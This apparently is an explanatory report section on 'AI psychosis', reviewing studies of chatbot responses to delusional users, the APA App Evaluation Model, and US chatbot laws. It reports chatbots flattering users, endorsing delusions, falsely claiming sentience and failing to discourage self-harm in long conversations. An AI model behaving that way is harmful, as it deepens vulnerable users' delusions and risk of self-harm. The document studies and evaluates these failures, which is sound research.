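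Danish researchers, including Østergaard, searched psychiatric notes for such cases. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the researchers found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most commonly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. thesolai's *AI Psychosis Guide*, a web guide and not a research paper, gives the number of records screened as nearly 54,000. That would be about one in 1,400, but it isn't a rate of harm among chatbot users, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot and others may have used one without their doctors asking about it or recording it.

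A survey by the Society of Digital Psychiatry suggests that clinicians encounter the problem more often than that. It collected 97 responses in January and February 2026, and 33.3% of the mental health professionals had encountered AI psychosis, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. But members of a digital psychiatry society are more likely than most clinicians to look for it, and those who had seen a case had more reason to reply. The figure is also a share of clinicians, not patients, so a clinician with one case among hundreds of patients counts the same as one with ten cases.

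These reports make it harder to generalize from King's remark that she had not seen AI directly worsen symptoms. She was describing her own practice, and one psychiatrist could easily miss an uncommon harm. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it. King reads the conversations that patients bring her, but patients with the most worrying ones may be the least likely to share them.

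### What chatbots do when a user is delusional

Researchers have better evidence about what the chatbots say. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages. In a sample they checked by hand, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time.

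More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Conversations tended to last more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

These figures show how thoroughly a chatbot can go along with a delusion, but not how often this happens. The participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The link with longer conversations also doesn't establish what causes what, because people deeply involved with a chatbot are more likely both to talk longer and to express love.

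*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models using conversations from 18 such users. The researchers took 589 excerpts containing 12,591 messages, stopped after each user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then scored each reply for 16 behaviors. One group, which the researchers call "delusional", includes endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient.

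GPT-4o showed behaviors from this group in 50.3% of scored replies, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Other developers' models ranged from about 13% for a small Qwen model to 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Larger and newer models were not consistently safer, and letting a model reason before answering made little difference.

Adding 100 earlier messages to a conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviors by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the same behavior had already appeared. With 350 more messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. These results support Torous's concern about very long conversations, and they mean that a one-message test may miss much of the risk.

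The *DelusionEval* percentages are for especially difficult conversations, which the researchers chose because the original chatbot had behaved badly. They also kept the original chatbot's replies in each excerpt instead of substituting the new model's, so the test could not detect whether a model that disagreed at the start would have changed the rest of the conversation.

ChatGPT can respond inappropriately even to a single message. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of it 79 statements suggesting psychosis and 79 neutral ones, and two clinicians rated how appropriate the 474 replies were. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic statements than for the neutral ones, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). For GPT-5 Auto, a paid version, they were about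 nine times higher. These are odds ratios, so they do not mean that the free version gave 43 times as many inappropriate replies. OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study came out.

Together, these tests strongly support King's point that a chatbot can amplify what a user brings to it. But they cover only half of the proposed loop, because they measure how often a model endorses a false belief, not whether the user believes it more firmly afterward.

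### Why cause and frequency remain unknown

Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who reported Ms. A's case, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. He described three possibilities to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic, which do not cause the mania. It could cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it could make an illness start sooner or become more severe in someone predisposed to it.

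All three can look the same in a case report, because in each the patient uses a chatbot heavily and is psychotic. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what would have happened without the chatbot, which one patient's history can't show, however detailed it is.

Case reports can't show how common the problem is either, because they include some of the people who became ill but leave out people who used a chatbot and stayed well. ChatGPT had 5.24 billion visits in May 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. With use on that scale, some people will by coincidence have a first psychotic episode during a period of heavy use. Pierre and colleagues expect that more cases should make it possible to estimate the problem's frequency, but researchers will also need to know how many users those cases came from.

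There is still little research on this question. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented cases. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis. The cautious half of King's statement is therefore also accurate, at least as a description of what researchers have shown.

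UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to study the chat logs of patients with mental illness alongside their psychiatric histories and treatment records. If the logs have reliable dates, the researchers could see whether a delusion appeared before or after heavy use began, and whether the patient or the chatbot raised the idea first. They could also check whether the patient became more certain after the chatbot agreed, and whether the patient had already stopped sleeping or taking medication. Sarma hopes to find patterns that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or, for children, alert parents.

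A study of patients alone could not show how many chatbot users become psychotic. Without a comparison group of similar people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well, researchers might also mistake ordinary features of heavy use for warning signs. The best test of whether chatbots cause psychosis would follow a large group of people without psychosis for years, and compare heavy and light users with similar sleep, drug use and family history. Chatbot companies already have much of the usage data. In their March 2026 study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues asked the companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

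## The safeguards she recommends and how they work in practice

Psychiatrists can follow King's advice without knowing whether chatbots cause psychosis. Her recommendations are spread across articles and interviews from 2021 to 2026 rather than collected in one list. They are fairly specific about what clinicians should do but much more general about developers and regulators.

### What clinicians should do

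In April 2026 King told HCPLive that clinicians should ask about AI during routine history taking instead of waiting for patients to mention it. They should ask how often a patient uses it and for what, since the answers can reveal excessive use or a chatbot that has replaced friends and family. They should also explain that the conversations are not confidential, which patients may not realize. King goes through the printouts patients bring her.

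One reason to ask everyone is that some patients don't mention their chatbot use. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported on a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A routine question might not have helped, because someone who hides suicidal thoughts can also hide chatbot use. But Torous, who asks every patient in his practice, estimated on the APA's *Mental Health Pathfinders* podcast that about four in ten will say they have used AI.

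A patient who believes his neighbors are spying on him could answer both of King's questions truthfully without mentioning that the chatbot's replies support this belief. Speakers at a 2026 psychiatry conference recommended also asking whether chatbot use is linked to anxiety, compulsions, delusions or suicidal thoughts, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage at Psych Congress Elevate*. The American Psychological Association's June 2026 guide gives patients more concrete rules than King does. It tells them to verify AI advice and limit their AI use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). The advice about sleep seems especially important for people prone to psychosis, since Ms. A, the patient in the UCSF case report, had lost sleep before both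 of her episodes.

King's earlier advice on smartphone apps also covers consent. In PsychiatryOnline's *APA App Advisor* (2021), written while she was a resident, she recommended discussing an app much as one would a medication, explaining the risks and benefits and making clear that the patient need not use it. The risks she listed included the sale of personal information, a lack of evidence, and missing crisis features. This advice assumes that the clinician is proposing the app. But patients have often been using a chatbot for months already, so the conversation is more likely to be about whether to change or stop that use.

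### The App Evaluation Model

The APA's 2023 advisory on AI referred members to the App Evaluation Model, Psychiatric News reported, as King did in her 2024 talk.

Torous's laboratory built the original version from 961 questions in 45 existing evaluation methods. The team removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 357 questions into five levels, according to *Methods for Navigating the Mobile Mental Health App Landscape for Clinical Use* (King, Emerson and colleagues, 2023). King then took part in the two-day revision in December 2019 that Lagan and colleagues described. The panel expanded a working list of 27 questions to 36 and picked eight of them as a quick screener for busy clinics.

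In *The App Evaluation Model*, the APA lists the current questions under five steps:

1. Access and background: who owns and funds the app, what it costs, whether it works on the patient's devices, and whether the developer has updated it in the last 180 days.
2. Privacy and security: what data the app collects, who receives them, whether the user can delete them, and whether the app can respond to safety concerns.
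3. Clinical foundation: whether the app does what its developer claims, whether its content is correct, and whether there is evidence of benefit for the intended use.
4. Usability: whether the app is easy to use, customizable and clear about what it is for.
5. Data integration towards therapeutic goal: whether patient and clinician can share and use the data, and whether the app helps their relationship.

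The order puts safety before usability, so an evaluator is less likely to come to like an app before noticing that it has no privacy policy. Lagan and colleagues gave a missing privacy policy as a reason to stop at the second level, since evidence and ease of use no longer matter to someone who insists on privacy. They put access first because a patient can't benefit from an app that doesn't work on their phone.

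King and colleagues wrote that if an app fails a lower level, no further evaluation is necessary. The APA's own instructions are looser. They set no minimum number of levels, and a clinician and patient may knowingly choose an app that meets few of them. The APA also doesn't score apps. *App Advisor*, its overview of the program, explains that a rating is valid only until the app's next update, often a few weeks away, and that an app may suit one patient and not another.

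In 2021 King explained one part of the model, how to judge whether an app comes from a "trusted source". She advised checking whether the developer is a government agency, a university or a private company, because a private company may be more likely to sell information. She also said that medical apps must follow HIPAA, but she and Emerson noted in a 2023 article that HIPAA doesn't cover every app.

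In 2024, as the APA prepared an update, King told PsychiatryOnline that it would feature questions about language and culture prominently. She also wanted material to help clinicians judge patients' digital literacy. Her quoted remarks don't mention AI. The panel met in April 2025 and added questions about AI, health equity and social factors, according to the APA's *App Advisor*. The APA lists King as a panel member but doesn't say who wrote the AI questions. In June 2026, the full list on the APA's website had no question that mentioned AI, so a psychiatrist who relies on that list has to apply general questions about apps to a chatbot.

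### A worked example

Suppose a man with schizophrenia, stable on medication, wants to use ChatGPT in the evenings to talk through his worries and ask about his symptoms. The APA leaves the decision about whether he should to him and his psychiatrist, and neither the APA nor King has published a judgment on a case like this.

ChatGPT passes the first level easily. Its owner is well known, it runs on phones and computers, and OpenAI updates it often. Recent updates are reassuring in an ordinary app because they show that someone still maintains it, but an update to a chatbot may change how it responds to a delusion. The psychiatrist should also ask which version the man would use, since the free version did worse than a paid one when Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT with psychotic statements.

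The result at the second level is mixed on privacy and poor on safety. OpenAI has a privacy policy that the man can read before he starts, but a policy alone does not guarantee confidentiality. The terms King objected to in 2023 may have changed, so the psychiatrist would need to check the current ones with him.

At this level, the psychiatrist also has to ask whether the app can respond to potential harms. OpenAI says its safeguards include referring users to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, according to KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*. A referral may help someone who says he wants to die, but it is much less likely to help someone who calmly explains that the television is sending him messages. Even the newer GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed delusions or showed related behaviors in the DelusionEval tests, and this man might have such conversations. ChatGPT therefore fails on safety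 for him, and a psychiatrist who followed King's strict version of the rule would stop here.

A psychiatrist who continued would find little clinical foundation. Torous says self-guided AI therapy seems to work about as well as a mindfulness or cognitive behavioral therapy app. That doesn't show it is safe or useful for people with schizophrenia.

At the third level, the APA also recommends downloading an app and trying it to see whether its content appears reasonable and harmless. This check could mislead. A psychiatrist who types ten questions into ChatGPT will probably get ten sensible answers, but a short trial can't detect problems that build up in long conversations. The psychiatrist also can't judge the accuracy of the content in advance, because the chatbot generates it during each conversation.

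ChatGPT does best on usability, but that is little reassurance for this patient. It is easy to use at any hour and highly customizable, as Ms. A found. By the fourth level, though, the APA assumes an app has already shown minimal privacy and safety risk and some apparent benefit, and ChatGPT has shown neither for this use. It also has no clearly defined scope, since people use it for everything from finding recipes to coping with grief.

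The last level can't be settled beforehand. The man could print his conversations and bring them to appointments, which might help him and his psychiatrist work together, though the psychiatrist would see only what he chose to share. If the chatbot told him he didn't have schizophrenia, as some of King's patients have reported, it might make working together harder.

The model therefore gives good reasons to advise him against using ChatGPT to discuss his symptoms, but those reasons don't rule out using it to draft a letter. The APA's questions are about an intended use, and the two of them could agree on a narrower use.

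### Where the model fits badly

The App Evaluation Model works reasonably well in this example because the psychiatrist knows about the plan and has other research to draw on. Often, psychiatrists have neither advantage. According to a poll cited by KFF Health News, nearly 60% of adults who used a chatbot for their mental health did not follow up with a professional. Unless those people evaluate the chatbot themselves, nobody does. When patients do see a psychiatrist, the psychiatrist has to ask King's routine question before the model can help.

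Chatbots also answer differently each time. The 2019 panel tried the model on a chatbot that provided cognitive behavioral therapy, and pairs of reviewers agreed closely across the apps they tested, including popular AI therapy apps. But this was three years before ChatGPT, when many mental health chatbots followed scripts. Today's language models can give widely inconsistent answers when the wording changes slightly, as Psychiatric News noted in 2024. Two careful reviewers could now disagree without either making a mistake, so they would need to ask the same thing many times and report how often the chatbot answered badly.

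A developer can also change a chatbot's language model without renaming the chatbot. The same Psychiatric News article argued that every such change calls for a thorough new evaluation, although a randomized trial can take months or years. The problem also affects small therapy apps, many of which run on models from OpenAI or other companies. Their founders told KFF Health News they worried that their apps would have the original model's safety flaws.

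Other methods may suit chatbots better. *Describing the Framework for AI Tool Assessment in Mental Health* presents criteria designed for generative AI and applies them to a platform for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Torous has said that the APA's new Council will develop questions to help psychiatrists decide which AI makes sense for which use, without naming a best or worst product. Automated tests such as DelusionEval can cover long conversations that psychiatrists don't have time to try. Their results would fit well at the third level if someone reran the tests after each change to the chatbot.

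### What developers should do

King made most of her requests to developers in a June 2023 article in Psychiatric News. She asked for better sources of information, stronger privacy protections, more openness about data and training methods, and models robust enough to prevent unforeseen harm. She later passed on a call for psychiatric benchmarks made at the APA webinar and co-authored a proposal for an online platform that would bring such tests together.

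These requests are sensible, but it would be hard to tell when a company had met them because King set no threshold for adequate sources or robustness. Her requests also don't cover crises, age limits or delusions. A developer could disclose all its training data and still release a chatbot that agrees with everything its users say.

The March 2026 HCPLive feature that quoted King also included more specific proposals from Dominic Sisti, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania. Sisti called for age restrictions, protocols for redirecting users in crisis, and compliance with HIPAA standards. Sisti also wanted chatbots to distinguish someone researching suicide methods from someone in danger.

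The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei gave a longer list to a House subcommittee in November 2025. In *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D*, Wei proposed that:

- chatbots offering emotional support include a route to human review
- companies keep anonymized logs of crises, including failed attempts to get someone help
- independent experts validate chatbots marketed for mental health, and repeat this as the models change
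- developers and users report harmful events, as part of continued monitoring after release
- developers remove features that prolong unhealthy conversations.

Wei also suggested publishing how often users discuss suicide, self-harm or psychosis and how the chatbot responds.

Other researchers have made the case for testing chatbots on delusional prompts, though King does not appear to have called for this publicly. Wei cited a 2025 study that tested responses to suicidal thoughts, delusions and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, general chatbots 60% to 80% of the time, and commercial therapy chatbots about half the time. Newer models may do better.

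These proposals are easier to enforce than King's because an outsider can check whether a company keeps a crisis log. It is less clear whether the proposals would work. Wei acknowledged that there was little or no research showing that disclosures reduce emotional dependence or help users stay in touch with reality, and that nobody knew whether age verification was effective. This lack of evidence supports King's repeated request for better research, but it is a weaker reason to delay crisis logs and harm reports, which would help produce that evidence.

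### What regulators should do

In 2023, King called for regulation that leaves room for innovation, but she has since added little detail. In April 2026 she was still asking for stronger evidence and a regulatory framework, and she hasn't said publicly which rules she would choose for chatbots.

King's most detailed regulatory ideas concern ordinary health apps. In their 2023 article, King and colleagues suggested that the US government adopt a version of the App Evaluation Model as a minimum standard and run a searchable public database classifying apps by risk. They also described Germany's "Fast-Track" system for lower-risk health apps, under which developers must meet requirements for safety, quality and data protection but have some flexibility in how and when they show that using the app is better than not using it. Her account of this system is probably the closest King has come to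 describing the balance she wants. The system would be harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose developer may not claim any health benefit.

### What US rules and companies require in late 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. A federal health department spokesperson told KFF Health News that AI-based products must show "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" before they go on sale. In practice, Torous says, every chatbot people now use for mental health is a wellness or consumer product that does not offer clinical care. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association says federal patient privacy protections don't apply to these apps either. In April 2026 the American Medical Association was still asking Congress for stronger safeguards, in *AMA urges Congress to strengthen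 safeguards for AI chatbots*.

States have done more. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect on November 5, 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts and to tell users, at the start of each interaction and every three hours, that the companion is not human, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a crisis protocol, and protect minors by blocking sexual content and prompting breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

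Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Oregon and Washington have passed companion chatbot laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. KFF Health News reported that Nevada, Illinois and California forbid apps from describing their chatbots as AI therapists.

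These laws partly meet King's request for accountability. California lets injured people sue, while in New York only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The crisis protocols and protections for minors are closer to Sisti and Wei's proposals than to King's requests. The main duties concern suicide, disclosure and children, so a company could meet them and still have a chatbot that supports an adult's delusion. Whether a general chatbot counts as a companion depends on each state's definition.

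Company safeguards are mostly voluntary and uneven. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Some developers publish "system cards" describing a model's limits and safety testing, but Wei noted that developers have sometimes chosen not to publish them and that most cards omit details of the training data. King's request for transparency therefore remains largely unmet.

Privacy safeguards don't work much better. In March 2026, KFF Health News looked at about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store. Several were listed as not tracking users or sharing data with advertisers, but their own privacy policies described doing so. Fifteen of the apps were listed as suitable for four-year-olds.
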